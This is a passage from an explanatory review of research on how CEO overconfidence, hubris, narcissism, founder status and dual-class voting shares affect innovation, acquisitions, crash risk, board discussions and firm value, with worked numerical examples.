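The same bias can be useful where executives are usually too cautious. Galasso and Simcoe (2011), in *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation*, start from the kind of career worries that Hirshleifer and Thakor described. An executive who underestimates the chance of failure will be less afraid to innovate.

Suppose a research project that is good for shareholders has a 50% chance of success. The chief executive's reputation gains 1 point from a success and loses 1.5 from a failure. A realistic executive expects to lose 0.25 points and rejects the project. An overconfident executive who puts the chance of success at 65% expects to gain about 0.13 points and accepts it. The same executive would still reject a poor project with a 20% chance, even after overestimating its chances by the same 15 percentage points. A much more overconfident executive would accept the poor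 project too.

Galasso and Simcoe applied Malmendier and Tate's option measure to large listed American companies from 1980 to 1994. Companies with overconfident chief executives obtained more patents, with each patent weighted by how often later patents cited it. The link was stronger in more competitive industries, as their theory predicts, and it remained when they compared different chief executives of the same company. Judging by the patents, these executives were also more likely to take their companies in new technological directions.

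*Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh, 2012) found a similar pattern for 1993 to 2003, using both option and press measures of overconfidence. Companies with overconfident chief executives had more volatile share returns and spent more on research. They also obtained more patents and citations for a given amount of research spending, but only in innovative industries.

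Overconfident chief executives spend more on research, whereas Naaman and Sun found that chief executives with a large share of executive pay spend less. Power and overconfidence are different, so a study that measures only one may miss the effect of the other.

Inside information is a more serious rival explanation here than for acquisitions. A chief executive who knows the company's laboratories are close to a breakthrough has good reason to hold options, and the patents will follow whether or not the executive is overconfident. Boards that want to change a company's technology may also look for a confident leader. The results based on press coverage help with the problem of inside information, although reporters may also hear about promising research.

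Chief executives with a gift for innovation can still make bad decisions about products. *CEO overconfidence and firm performance* (Miao, Coombs and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Steve Jobs, who insisted that the Apple III computer have no fan or air vents so that it would run quietly. The computer overheated so badly that the connections between its chips melted.

### Crashes and misreporting

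Overconfident chief executives may also be slow to recognise failure. Kim, Wang and Zhang (2016), in *CEO Overconfidence and Stock Price Crash Risk*, argue that they explain away bad news about their own projects and continue them too long. Suppose a division loses $20 million a year, but the chief executive expects it to recover and the accounts do not show the losses. If the losses are revealed after five years, investors learn of $100 million at once instead of $20 million each year.

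In a large sample of companies from 1993 to 2010, Kim and colleagues found that those with overconfident chief executives had a higher risk of share price crashes. The link was weaker at companies with more conservative accounting, which records likely losses early, and stronger where the chief executive dominated the top team. Aldawsari, however, linked chief executive power to a lower crash risk. Together, the two findings suggest that power is dangerous when the person holding it misjudges the company's prospects.

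Optimism can distort a company's accounts even without intent to deceive. *Executive overconfidence and the slippery slope to financial misreporting* (Schrand and Zechman, 2012) examined 49 companies that had faced enforcement action by the US Securities and Exchange Commission over their accounts. Only about a quarter of the cases met the legal standard for intent from the start. In the others, the first misstatement reflected optimism that was not necessarily deliberate.

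Optimistic reporting causes trouble in later years. Suppose a company earns $95 million, but its chief executive makes generous assumptions about future sales and reports $100 million. If the sales do not appear, the company must subtract the missing $5 million from next year's earnings. If it again earns $95 million and the executive wants to report $100 million, the gap is now $10 million. At some point the executive has to admit the mistake or knowingly misstate the accounts. Schrand and Zechman found support for this explanation in a sample of technology companies and in a broader one.

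Misreporting harms people who relied on the accounts, including lenders and new shareholders. The study is weaker evidence of how common the problem is, because regulators do not catch every company that misreports. Overconfident executives may also be easier to catch, if they take less care to hide what they believe to be true.

### Effects on average performance

*Nothing Ventured, Nothing Gained* (Burkhard, Siren and colleagues, 2023) combined 199 earlier studies and found that overconfidence was good for company performance on average, partly because it led to greater risk-taking in strategy. These links were generally stronger where managers had more discretion.

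Miao and colleagues also found a positive link, using 50 samples with 269,512 observations in total. The average correlation between overconfidence and performance was 0.13 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.17), so overconfidence accounts for less than 2% of the variation in performance. The correlation was 0.10 before they adjusted it for random error in both measures, which they assumed hides part of the link.

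The correlation also varies widely between studies. Miao and colleagues estimate that 80% of true correlations lie between −0.07 and 0.32. If these follow a bell curve, the correlation is negative in about one setting in five. It was stronger in countries that prize assertiveness (0.15) than in others (0.05), and stronger in individualistic cultures than in collectivist ones.

Miao and colleagues tested whether overconfidence improves performance through "entrepreneurial orientation", a company's tendency to innovate, take risks and act ahead of its rivals. Overconfidence had an estimated effect of 0.20 on this tendency, which had an estimated effect of 0.27 on performance. The product of the two, 0.05, is about two-fifths of the overall correlation of 0.13 between overconfidence and performance. Burkhard and colleagues also found that risk-taking explains only part of this link.

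Studies differ on where overconfidence helps most. The results of Burkhard and colleagues suggest a stronger link in technology industries, where managerial discretion is usually high. Miao and colleagues found no significant difference between high- and low-technology industries, but they had only two high-technology samples and four low-technology ones, too few to cast much doubt on the larger analysis or on the patent studies.

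A positive correlation does not show that overconfidence improves performance. The option measure can count a chief executive as overconfident only after the share price has risen well above the option's exercise price, so successful companies will have more "overconfident" chief executives even if the trait has no effect. Malmendier and Tate avoided much of this problem with Holder 67 by comparing only executives whose options had all passed the threshold, but simple correlations do not correct for it. Miao and colleagues found similar results for other measures of overconfidence, which is somewhat reassuring, though success may also make executives sound confident in interviews and surveys.

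The combined results are compatible with the evidence on acquisitions, because an overconfident chief executive may lose money on takeovers and make more from new products. Average performance is also a poor guide to how much results vary.

### When an overconfident chief executive decides alone

In the earlier example of five executives, each person's errors averaged zero over many decisions. An overconfident executive's errors do not. If the CEO overestimates returns by 20% and the other four judge them correctly, the company's estimate is too high by

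CEO's weight × 20%

With equal weights of 0.2, the company overestimates returns by 4%. With a CEO weight of 0.8, it overestimates them by 16% in every decision. Giving an overconfident CEO more power can therefore make results worse on average as well as more variable, unless the CEO's bias offsets too much caution elsewhere in the company.

Overconfident chief executives may also keep more responsibility for themselves. *Leave It to Me*, by Josefy, Smith and Greene, examined whether chief executives delegated responsibility for acquisitions to other senior executives. The sample covered 3,690 merger and acquisition announcements, according to NC State (2026), Smith's employer. Overconfident chief executives were less likely to delegate. They also adjusted their delegation less to the complexity of the task and the company, although complexity is a good reason to seek help.

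The gap grew with the buyer's number of business lines. In AlphaGalileo's *Overconfident CEOs Are Less Likely to Delegate Responsibility*, Smith calls this remarkable, because a chief executive with more businesses to follow should gain more from other people's expertise. The study did not test whether keeping control led to worse acquisitions, which Smith leaves to later research. Still, its findings are another reason to think that formal titles may understate how concentrated decisions are.

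Malmendier and Tate suggest that debt and more active independent directors could restrain overconfident chief executives where pay cannot. *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence* (Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda, 2014) found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act increased oversight, overconfident chief executives took less risk and their companies performed better, which suggests that restraint need not remove the benefits of overconfidence.

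## Hubris and narcissism in chief executives

A buyer can overpay for companies even if its estimates of their value are right on average. Roll (1986), in *The Hubris Hypothesis of Corporate Takeovers*, attributed this to hubris, an exaggerated self-belief in people with power that past success and praise often strengthen. Roll's bidders need only trust their own estimates too much, whereas the overconfident executives in the stock option studies expected returns that were too high.

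### Why the winning bidder overpays

Suppose a company is worth $100 million, its shares trade at that value, and a takeover would add nothing. Five possible buyers estimate its worth at $84 million, $93 million, $100 million, $106 million and $117 million. Their average estimate is correct. The three lowest do not bid, because shareholders will not sell below the market price and none of the three thinks the company is worth more. The other two bid until one stops at $106 million. The most optimistic buyer wins at about that price and loses about $6 million, though it thinks it has gained about $11 million.

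The errors don't cancel out, because underestimates never turn into deals. If every buyer's error were twice as large, the winner would pay $112 million and lose $12 million. A careful bidder would realise that winning means having the highest estimate, and would bid well below that estimate. Economists call the loss from forgetting this the winner's curse. Roll attributed it to "the overbearing presumption of bidders that their valuations are correct".

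The $6 million goes to the target's shareholders. Now suppose the takeover would add $10 million in value. Every estimate rises by $10 million, and the winner pays $116 million for something worth $110 million. The buyer still loses $6 million, even though the deal created value. So a fall in the buyer's share price is a sign of overpayment, but it doesn't show that the merger failed to create value.

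Because of selection, concentrated power can make acquisitions less profitable even when nobody's estimates are biased. In the earlier example with unrelated errors, a dominant CEO made the company's errors about 80% larger, but they still averaged zero. If only overestimates lead to deals, larger errors also mean worse results on average. If a single possible buyer pays its full estimate and each executive's error has a standard deviation of $10 million, a company run by five equal executives would overpay by an average of about $3.6 million per deal, and one with the dominant CEO by about $6.4 million.

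### Praise, success and the price of acquisitions

In 1997 Mathew Hayward and Donald Hambrick studied 106 large acquisitions to see whether chief executives' hubris helped explain the premium, the amount a buyer pays above the target's market value. They used three signs that a chief executive might have an inflated view of his or her own ability: the buyer's recent performance, recent praise for the chief executive in the business press, and the chief executive's pay relative to the next-highest-paid executive, which they treated as a measure of self-importance.

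Each sign of hubris was associated with higher acquisition premiums, as was a combined score. The association was stronger when the board had many inside directors or the chief executive also chaired it. On average, the buyers' shareholders lost money, and they lost more when hubris and premiums were higher.

The shareholders' losses are the best evidence in the study that these chief executives were overpaying. Successful managers might have good reason to pay more if they can run the target better than its current managers, but then their shareholders should not have lost more than others.

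It is less clear that hubris was the reason. Success also brings cash and a high share price, either of which makes an expensive deal easier to finance. The pay gap is closely related to the CEO pay slice, so a chief executive who scores high on self-importance would usually score high on power too. Treating inside directors as a sign of a weak board also fits poorly with Adams and colleagues' view that a chief executive who is the only insider on the board has more power.

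### Confidence learned from earlier deals

If success leads to hubris, chief executives should make worse acquisitions after a good one. *Are Overconfident CEOs Born or Made?* (Billett and Qian, 2008) followed individual chief executives from one acquisition to the next. Investors reacted neutrally to first deals and negatively to later ones. Chief executives whose earlier deals had gone well were more likely to buy again, but their later deals still led to losses. According to Newswise's *Researchers Link Questionable Mergers to CEO Arrogance*, the sample covered deals from 1980 to 2002, and later deals reduced the buyer's value by an average of 1.5%.

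Billett and Qian think that acquisitions succeed or fail largely by chance, and that chief executives who get lucky credit their own skill, which psychologists call self-attribution bias. Suppose a chief executive starts with a 20% chance of being a gifted dealmaker, whose deals succeed 70% of the time, and an 80% chance of being an ordinary one, whose deals succeed half the time. After three successes and three failures, the chance of being gifted is about 13%. A chief executive who counts the successes and dismisses the failures as bad luck will put it at 41%.

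Chief executives bought more of their own company's shares before later deals than before first ones. That would be odd if they knew that only poor targets remained, so the purchases count against the explanation that later deals are worse because companies buy the best targets first. Like late option exercise, the purchases also count against empire-building as a motive.

The evidence that success changed these people is weaker. Those who were overconfident from the start probably made more deals, so they would account for a larger share of later deals than of first ones. Later deals would then be worse on average even if nobody's confidence had grown.

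### Narcissism and bold strategies

Hubris depends on feedback. *Executive Personality, Capability Cues, and Risk Taking* (Chatterjee and Hambrick, 2011) introduced the term "capability cues" for signals that executives may read as evidence of their current ability. Narcissism is a more lasting trait, which psychologists believe everyone has to some degree. *It's All about Me* (Chatterjee and Hambrick, 2007) described highly narcissistic chief executives as people with very inflated views of themselves who constantly need others to reinforce those views.

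A narcissistic chief executive might take risks without misjudging them. A spectacular success attracts more praise than a steady profit, so an executive who wants attention may prefer a gamble that is no better on average than a safer choice.

Few chief executives will fill in a personality questionnaire for a researcher, so Chatterjee and Hambrick collected five signs of narcissism from public documents for 111 chief executives in the computer hardware and software industries between 1992 and 2004. They scored the prominence of the chief executive's photograph in the annual report from 1 point (no photograph) to 4 (alone, and filling more than half a page). They counted how often company press releases named the chief executive, and how often he or she used words such as "I" and "my" in interviews. They also divided the chief executive's cash pay and non-cash pay each by that of the second-highest-paid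 executive.

In their later years at the company, more narcissistic chief executives changed strategy more and made more and larger acquisitions. Performance varied more among their companies, which had higher highs and lower lows than the industry average, according to the American Management Association. Each company's profits were also more volatile over time.

On average performance, however, *New study measures narcissistic CEOs' effect on corporate strategy, performance* (2007) quotes Chatterjee and Hambrick as finding that narcissists "do not generate systematically a better or worse performance". The study included only 111 people, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. If the true correlation were 0.13, the figure Miao and colleagues report for overconfidence and performance, a simple comparison with that many people would detect it only about a quarter of the time.

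The result on extremes resembles what Tang and colleagues found for dominant chief executives, but the two studies are not fully independent. Both cover American computer companies, and Chatterjee and Hambrick's period includes every year that Tang and colleagues studied. The same doubts about the industry and the dot-com years therefore apply to both.

### Personality or power?

A full-page photograph in the annual report reflects a chief executive's power as well as vanity. The pay ratios are even harder to separate from power, because other researchers use nearly the same numbers to measure it. When a study finds extreme results under "narcissistic" chief executives, the cause may therefore be their power rather than their narcissism.

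Some versions of the measure are even harder to interpret. Antoinette Rijsenbilt and Harry Commandeur use a narcissism score based on 15 signs, including duality, the chief executive's other titles, and the number and value of the company's acquisitions. Using that score to explain acquisitions would be circular, because acquisitions are part of the score.

If the signs all reflect one trait, they should rise and fall together. Researchers usually check this with Cronbach's alpha. For k signs whose average correlation with one another is r̄,

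alpha = k × r̄ / [1 + (k − 1) × r̄]

A Cronbach's alpha of about 0.7 or more is usually acceptable. Correlations between Chatterjee and Hambrick's five signs of narcissism ranged from 0.24 to 0.51. An average correlation of 0.375 would give an alpha of 0.75, the value they obtained. In 2020 James Van Scotter reviewed 43 studies that took this approach. Only six of them, covering about 5% of the chief executives, reported an alpha that met the minimum standard. Van Scotter also followed the original procedure in three new samples and did not get acceptable results in any of them.

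Even signs that agree with one another could reflect something other than narcissism. Chatterjee and Hambrick asked five stock analysts to rate 39 of the chief executives in their sample. The ratings correlated with the index at 0.82, but the analysts may have based their opinions on the same publicity. In later work by David Zhu and Guoli Chen, two psychologists rated 24 chief executives after watching interviews with them, and those ratings correlated with the index at 0.84. Another team that used video ratings found a correlation of only 0.40.

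Irmela Koch-Bayram and Torsten Biemann tested the index against the Narcissistic Personality Inventory, the standard questionnaire. They asked 601 people to imagine running one of America's 500 largest companies. Participants picked a photograph for the annual report, set their own pay and their deputy's, and chose the wording of press releases. An index built from these choices had a correlation of just 0.26 with the questionnaire. Among 97 real managing directors and chief executives in Germany, the correlation was 0.15, which could easily be due to chance.

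These figures may be low partly because the experiments imitated the index poorly, since the three signs in the larger experiment had an alpha of only 0.17. Correcting for random error in both measures would raise the correlation from 0.26 to about 0.66, although such a large correction is unreliable. Random error usually makes a real link harder to detect, so it would not by itself explain why Chatterjee and Hambrick found one, but a measure that partly captures power could.

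Koch-Bayram and Biemann also varied the imaginary company's results to see whether success makes people look more narcissistic. The 601 participants promoted themselves more after a good year than a bad one, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but the German managers did the opposite. The index therefore seems to respond to circumstances as well as to personality, though the direction of the effect is uncertain.

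How researchers measure narcissism also affects what they conclude about company performance. Honsová, Kubíček and Pauknerová combined 124 studies from 2007 to 2025. Companies whose chief executives scored high on narcissism questionnaires often performed slightly worse or showed no clear difference, while companies whose chief executives were rated as narcissistic by other people performed slightly better. Studies that inferred narcissism from photographs, pay and similar signs had mixed results. In *Is a Narcissistic Boss an Asset or a Liability for a Company*, an article from their university, Honsová suggests that studies may conflict because researchers still lack a practical and reliable measure, not necessarily because narcissists help some companies and harm others.

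### Whether power changes judgement

Personality and power would be even harder to separate if power changed how people think. *Power, Optimism, and Risk-Taking* (Anderson and Galinsky, 2006) reports five studies that tested this. Some of them "primed" people to feel powerful, which researchers often do by asking participants to write about a time when they had power over someone else.

People who felt powerful, whether in general or because of the priming, judged risks more optimistically. In one study they were more willing to have unprotected sex, and in another they revealed more of their interests in a negotiation, which the other side could have exploited. Anderson and Galinsky traced the effect to optimism about risks, not to greater confidence in their own abilities among powerful people. The effect was weaker when powerful people felt a sense of responsibility.

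Newswise reported that the participants were students but that the findings apply to chief executives and heads of state. This is a large extrapolation, because a chief executive has real power for years, may lose a career over a bad decision, and has usually had long practice at judging business risks.

Another weakness of priming is that participants may guess what the researcher expects and act accordingly. *The problem of demand effects in power studies* (Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues, 2021) compared priming with a method that gives people actual power. In each group of seven, one person chose how to divide lottery tickets among five others, while the seventh only watched. Among the 1,632 participants, many more guessed the study's purpose after priming than after handing out tickets.

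Khademi and colleagues found that power slightly raised the amount of risk people said they would take, but had no significant effect on either of two choices that affected their earnings. The earlier result may therefore have come partly from people describing how they thought a powerful person would behave.

*The effect of state and trait power on financial risk-taking* (Sekścińska, Rudzinska-Wojciechowska and Jaworska, 2022) reached a different conclusion, although its participants also won or lost rewards. In an experiment with 388 Polish adults, those who felt powerful were more optimistic, invested more and made riskier gambles than a control group or people who felt powerless. They did not see the risks as smaller, although Anderson and Galinsky had explained the effect that way.

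The study by Khademi and colleagues deserves more weight partly because it was larger. If the groups within each study were equal in size, it could reliably detect an effect less than half as large as the smallest that the Polish experiment could. But Khademi and colleagues tested only two choices, both online, so they cannot rule out an effect on other decisions.

Related experiments have replicated poorly. The best-known tested "power posing", the claim that standing in an expansive posture makes people take more risks. FORRT's *Power Posing*, part of a database of repeat studies, lists three attempts to reproduce it. Two failed and one had mixed results. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* lists one attempt to reproduce the finding that power makes people worse at seeing others' points of view, and that attempt also failed.

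Priming does not always make people feel powerful. In *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, it failed to do so in the first two of three preregistered studies. This may be because, as Lammers and colleagues suggest, recalling a time in power works only when the memory comes easily. If so, we could learn little about chief executives from priming, because they are already in power and don't need to recall a time when they were.

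Given these failures, laboratory work gives little support to the claim that appointing someone chief executive will make them reckless, though the failures do not rule out that years of real power change judgement. Billett and Qian's evidence comes from actual chief executives, but in their data success may have raised a chief executive's confidence and influence at the same time.

### Steering the board's discussion

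A chief executive can also change how other people judge a risk. *Setting the tone to get their way* (Tuggle, Borgholthaus and colleagues, 2024) studied this using board meeting transcripts, which outsiders almost never see, from 88 listed American companies with 197 chief executives. The meetings took place between 1994 and 2015, according to *How narcissistic CEOs steer boardroom conversations toward risk-taking* (Dolan, 2024).

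Tuggle and colleagues used software to measure how positively directors spoke about taking risks. Directors spoke more positively under more narcissistic chief executives, especially those who also chaired the board. Companies whose boards spoke more positively about risk later spent more on risky strategies.

A chair can shape a discussion by deciding who speaks and by inviting outside experts who favour a plan. The Strategic Management Society, whose journal published the study, adds that a chair can also choose where the board meets, and suggests a tropical location in winter to make directors more agreeable. The chair can do all of this without overruling anyone, so the vote may be unanimous even though one person has largely determined the outcome.

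The chief executive may also influence who those directors are. INSEAD Knowledge describes research in which new directors were more likely to be as narcissistic as a narcissistic chief executive if the chief executive had more power over the board. The same may be true of senior managers. *Narcissism at the CEO–TMT Interface* (Junge, Graf-Vlachy and colleagues, 2024) used LinkedIn profiles to estimate the narcissism of 12,791 executives at 1,582 American companies. It predicted that narcissistic chief executives would attract narcissistic colleagues and lose more of their senior team, and found substantial though incomplete support. A team formed this way may share many of its leader's errors, and people who disagree may be among the first to leave.

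The transcripts show more than lists of titles can, but the sample may be biased. The 88 companies came from a pool of more than 1,900, and *Study shows how narcissistic CEOs influence boards of directors* (2024) reports that the researchers had to ask companies for their transcripts. Boards with embarrassing meetings may have been less willing to share theirs. Tuggle and colleagues also measured narcissism by photographs, press releases and relative pay, so the chief executives they rated most narcissistic may simply have been the most powerful.

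Directors may also speak warmly about a risk because it is worth taking. A company with a promising new product would have cheerful board meetings and spend heavily on it even if its chief executive were modest and quiet. To distinguish the effect of persuasion from that of good prospects, researchers would need to know whether boards that heard more enthusiasm approved projects that turned out worse.

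## Founder-CEOs and shares with extra votes

Founders who still run their companies usually have power beyond the job itself, because they own a large block of shares and know the business better than the directors who oversee them. Fahlenbrach (2009), in *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance*, studied 2,327 large American companies from 1992 to 2002 and found that a founder was in charge in about 11% of firm-years. These founders had been chief executive for 16 years on average and held a median stake of 6.7%, compared with 6 years and 0.4% for other chief executives.

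Many founders see the company as their life's work, which can make them strongly attached to one plan. A founder who leads a large listed company has also succeeded where most founders fail, through skill, luck or both. Comparing founders with hired managers therefore mixes the effects of power, ownership, personality and past success. In the 2005 study by Adams and colleagues, share returns varied most under founders, but any of these factors could be the reason.

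### Investment, acquisitions and share returns

Founders invest more than the chief executives who replace them. Fahlenbrach's sample included 123 handovers from a founder to a non-founder, which allowed comparisons within the same company. Yearly research spending was about 1.2 percentage points of assets higher under the founder, against an average of 5.3%. Spending on buildings and equipment was 2.4 points higher, against an average of 6.2%, though this difference is only marginally significant.

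Fahlenbrach's estimates imply that founders also made about 46% more acquisitions within their own industry than other chief executives did, but no more outside it. The total value of their deals was similar, so their average deal was smaller. Investors did not react badly to founders' deals, but they did react badly to deals by the overconfident chief executives in Malmendier and Tate's study.

The share returns are harder to explain. An investor who put equal amounts into every founder-led company in the sample from 1993 to 2002 would have earned 8.3% a year more than company size, sensitivity to the market and other standard factors predicted. The gap was 4.4% a year after Fahlenbrach allowed for industry, company age, the chief executive's tenure and shareholding, and other factors. The standard error implies a range of roughly 0.4% to 8.4% around that second estimate.

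Anyone can look up whether a founder runs a company, so share prices should already have reflected any reliable benefit. Fahlenbrach checked whether profits at founder-led companies had repeatedly surprised investors and found no sign that they had. Founders may also have pursued risky growth strategies that happened to suit the 1990s boom, and ten good years are weak evidence about a strategy that might fail badly once in twenty years. An earlier study of 47 founder-led companies from 1980 to 1991 found no overall effect on returns.

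### Overconfidence among founders

Founders may invest more because they expect more from their projects. In *Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?*, Lee, Hwang and Chen (2017) compared founders with hired chief executives at American companies in the S&P 1500 index from 2008 to 2012. Founders used fewer negative words on Twitter and in earnings calls. They were more likely to publish earnings forecasts that turned out too high, and how they handled their stock options implied that they thought their shares were undervalued.

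The forecasts are the best of this evidence because researchers can check them against what happened, whereas cheerful language may just be salesmanship.

Lee and colleagues also report that investors seemed unaware of founders' overconfidence. If so, investors probably overpaid for founders' companies and earned poor returns later. Fahlenbrach found the opposite for an earlier period, so at least one of the two patterns may not last.

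*Does Founder CEO Status Affect Firm Risk Taking?* reports a similar link between founders and risk in a large survey of Chinese chief executives, and attributes it to overconfidence. The link was weaker when the chief executive also chaired the board, which is some evidence against the idea that extra power gives an overconfident founder more room to take risks.

### Whether founders raise value or stay because value is high

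Founder-led companies have higher market values relative to their assets (Tobin's Q), but the founder may still be there because the company succeeded. Fahlenbrach therefore used two instruments: whether the company bore a founder's name when it listed, and whether it dated from before 1940, in which case its founders were presumably dead. With these instruments, having a founder in charge raised Tobin's Q by about 26% using one method and 68% using another. Comparing founders with their successors at the same company gave a smaller effect, which Fahlenbrach reports as 12.7%, though dividing by the average used for the 26% figure gives about 17%.

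A company's name is a doubtful instrumental variable. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) criticises another study for using it, because when a company is named after a person, the founding family is often still involved. Family involvement may affect the company's value whoever is chief executive.

In *Understanding the Relationship between Founder-CEOs and Firm Performance* (2005; journal version 2009), Adams, Almeida and Ferreira also asked how performance affects a founder's chance of staying. They studied 321 large American companies, using founders' deaths and the number of founders as instruments, as in their work on volatility.

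In a simple comparison, a company with an average Q of 2.05 would lose 0.37 points if its chief executive were not a founder. The estimated loss was 0.78 points in a model designed for yes-or-no variables such as founder status, and 3 points with standard instrumental variables. A 3-point loss is impossible because it would take Q below zero, and Adams and colleagues also doubted that the true effect could be so large. All three estimates favour founders, but they differ too much to show how large the benefit is.

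More surprisingly, they found that founders tended to leave after very good performance as well as after very bad. A founder may wait to leave until the company is in good shape, find it easier then to pass control to an heir, or want to sell shares while the price is high. Simple comparisons between companies with and without founder-CEOs would then understate founders' effect, because founders would already have left some of the best companies.

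Before-and-after comparisons can also make founders look better than they are if founders tend to retire after unusually good years. Suppose a company's Q fluctuates around 2 by chance, and its founder retires after a year in which Q reached 3. Q will probably fall under the next chief executive, even if the two are equally good.

Sudden deaths avoid the problem of timing, but share-price reactions to them are hard to interpret. Adams and colleagues describe a 1985 study by Johnson and others in which share prices rose after founders died suddenly and barely moved after the deaths of other executives. Investors may have thought the company was better off without the founder, or they may have expected the founder's large shareholding to break up, making a profitable takeover more likely. Researchers still disagree about the overall effect of founder-CEOs on performance, and *Til Death Do Us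 Part* (2022) lists several studies that found it to be negative.

### The founders who are missing

Studies of listed companies leave out founders whose companies never listed. Suppose 100 founders keep control of their start-ups and 100 others give it up. Ten of the first group's companies list at $1 billion each, and 40 of the second group's list at $500 million each. The rest fail and are worth nothing. Among the listed companies, those whose founders kept control are worth twice as much as the others. Across all 200 start-ups, those whose founders kept control are worth an average of $100 million, half the $200 million average for the other group.

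Adams and colleagues argue that survivorship bias is not a major concern in their estimates. They picked companies from a 1998 list and traced them back, while Anderson and Reeb picked companies from a 1992 index and followed them forward. The results were almost identical. However, both samples contain only companies that had already become large.

Wasserman (2017), in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, studied much younger companies, using surveys of 6,130 private American start-ups in technology and life sciences from 2005 to 2012. A start-up scored one point if a founder was still chief executive and another if founders and other insiders held most of the board seats. Each point was associated with a 17% to 22% lower valuation. Companies where founders kept both kinds of control were therefore worth about 31% to 39% less than companies where they kept neither.

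Wasserman's explanation is that a growing company needs money, experienced managers and contacts, and the people who supply them want a say in return. Lew Cirne, who founded the software company Wily Technology in 1997, gave investors three of the five board seats. The board later replaced him with a more experienced manager, who led the company to a $375 million sale. The founder of the French company Steria refused outside investors and stayed in charge, but the company grew much more slowly.

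The link was stronger in start-ups at least three years old, when selling a product and managing a larger staff may call for skills that an inventor lacks. But a higher value may also reduce a founder's control, because a start-up that investors already admire can raise more money, and each new investor may ask for a board seat. Wasserman compared some start-ups with themselves over time, which removes permanent differences between them but does not rule out this reverse effect. Companies that had already closed could not answer the survey, so even this sample misses some failures.

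Giving up control may also raise a start-up's risk. *For Startups Giving Up Control Is Key to Creating Value*, published in strategy+business, describes venture capitalists as pushing the start-ups they invest in to "swing for the fences". Founder control of start-ups might therefore go with lower average value and less variable results, the reverse of the pattern in large listed companies.

### How a 10% stake becomes a majority of votes

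A founder who sells shares to raise money normally gives up votes with them. A dual-class structure avoids this by giving some shares, usually the founders', more votes than others. In the most common American arrangement, the public buys shares with one vote each and insiders keep shares with ten.

Suppose a company has 100 million shares, all with the same claim on profits. The founder owns 10 million with ten votes each, and the public owns 90 million with one vote each. The founder has 100 million votes out of 190 million, or 52.6%, and can win any ordinary vote alone, including the election of directors.

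If a founder owns a fraction s of the shares, each with k votes, and everyone else has one vote a share,

founder's share of votes = ks / (ks + 1 − s)

If a founder's shares carry k votes each and all other shares carry one, the founder holds a majority of the votes by owning more than 1/(k + 1) of the company's shares. With ten votes a share, a stake of just over 9.1% is enough.

| Founder's stake | Votes with one vote a share | Votes with ten votes a share |
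|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 34.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 52.6% |
| 20% | 20% | 71.4% |
| 30% | 30% | 81.1% |

The gap between votes and economic stake, often called the "wedge", affects who pays for a mistake. If the company in the example loses $100 million on the founder's favourite project, the founder bears $10 million of the loss and the other shareholders bear $90 million. A founder who would pay $15 million to see the project tried has reason to go ahead even knowing it will fail.

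According to Adams and Ferreira, companies whose shares carry unequal votes, known as dual-class companies, rose from about 10% of American stock market listings in 2000 to 35% in 2025. By value, they made up close to 95% of technology listings in 2025. A founder was chief executive at 47% of dual-class companies when they listed, compared with 38% of other companies. SpaceX used ten-vote shares when it listed in June 2026.

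### An advantage that fades with age

Older research gave dual-class shares a poor reputation. *Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) studied American dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002. On average, insiders held about 60% of the votes and 40% of the economic stake. Companies were worth more where insiders had a larger economic stake, and less where insiders had more votes.

The evidence on insiders' votes is weaker than the evidence on their economic stake. When Gompers and colleagues used instrumental variables, the effect of votes lost almost all statistical significance, while the effect of the economic stake generally held up. Part of the problem may therefore be that insiders stand to lose too little if the company does badly. The sample also leaned towards family and media companies, so it is of limited use for judging young technology companies run by their founders.

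More recent studies account for a company's age. Adams and Ferreira describe work by Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, who paired 563 dual-class companies with similar single-class ones. At the end of the year they listed, the dual-class companies had an average Q of 3.20, about 14% above their matches' average of 2.81. The advantage lasted about six years and then became a discount of about 0.2 points. Only companies with a founder under 49 in a top position had the early advantage.

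Insiders' economic stakes fell from 44% to 34% over the first eight years, while the wedge grew from 15 to 23 percentage points. The later discount was concentrated in companies where the wedge had grown. This fits the earlier finding on insiders' stakes, but the discount may also partly reflect which companies remain. If buyers take over weak single-class companies while weak dual-class companies stay independent, the remaining dual-class companies will look worse even if the share structure does no harm.

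Share price reactions give some support to the idea that the effect of dual-class shares depends on a company's age. In a 2019 study by Kim and Michaely, young companies' shares rose by about 3.5% when they announced a switch to dual-class shares, while mature companies' shares fell. When mature companies announced a return to equal votes, their shares rose by 4.4%. But companies choose when to make these changes, so investors may have been reacting partly to other news.

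In the 1930s, Belgian companies with dual-class shares faced two changes they had not chosen. The Brussels stock exchange began marking them with asterisks, and parliament abolished the structure in 1934. Moortgat and colleagues reported in 2025 that shares in companies that had adopted the structure late, mostly after listing, fell sharply when the asterisks appeared and rose at abolition. Shares in companies that had used it from the start were unaffected by the asterisks and fell slightly at abolition. Adams and Ferreira caution that these companies' shares would have moved together on the same news, which makes the result less certain than the number of companies implies.

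### Protection for long projects and for mistakes

The main argument for extra votes is that some good projects look bad for years. Suppose a founder with a 10% stake can choose a quick project worth $100 million or a slow one worth $150 million, and neither value depends on who finishes the project. The slow project's early results will be disappointing, and there is a 40% chance that shareholders will remove the founder because of them. Staying in charge is worth $15 million to the founder.

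The quick project gives the founder $10 million from the shares and $15 million from keeping the job, for a total of $25 million. The slow one gives $15 million from the shares and a 60% chance of keeping the job, which is worth $9 million, for a total of $24 million. The founder therefore chooses the quick project, which costs the other shareholders $45 million. With a majority of votes, the founder is sure to keep the job, can expect $30 million from the slow project, and chooses it. Chemmanur and Jiao built a formal model on this idea in 2012 and concluded that founders with strong reputations would choose dual-class shares in industries where long projects are worth most.

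Extra votes protect the founder's project just as strongly if the founder is wrong. Suppose the founder believes the slow project is worth $150 million, but it is really worth $60 million. The other shareholders then lose $36 million compared with the quick project, and they cannot vote to stop the slow one. A board would normally act on poor early results, but these look the same whether or not the project is sound.

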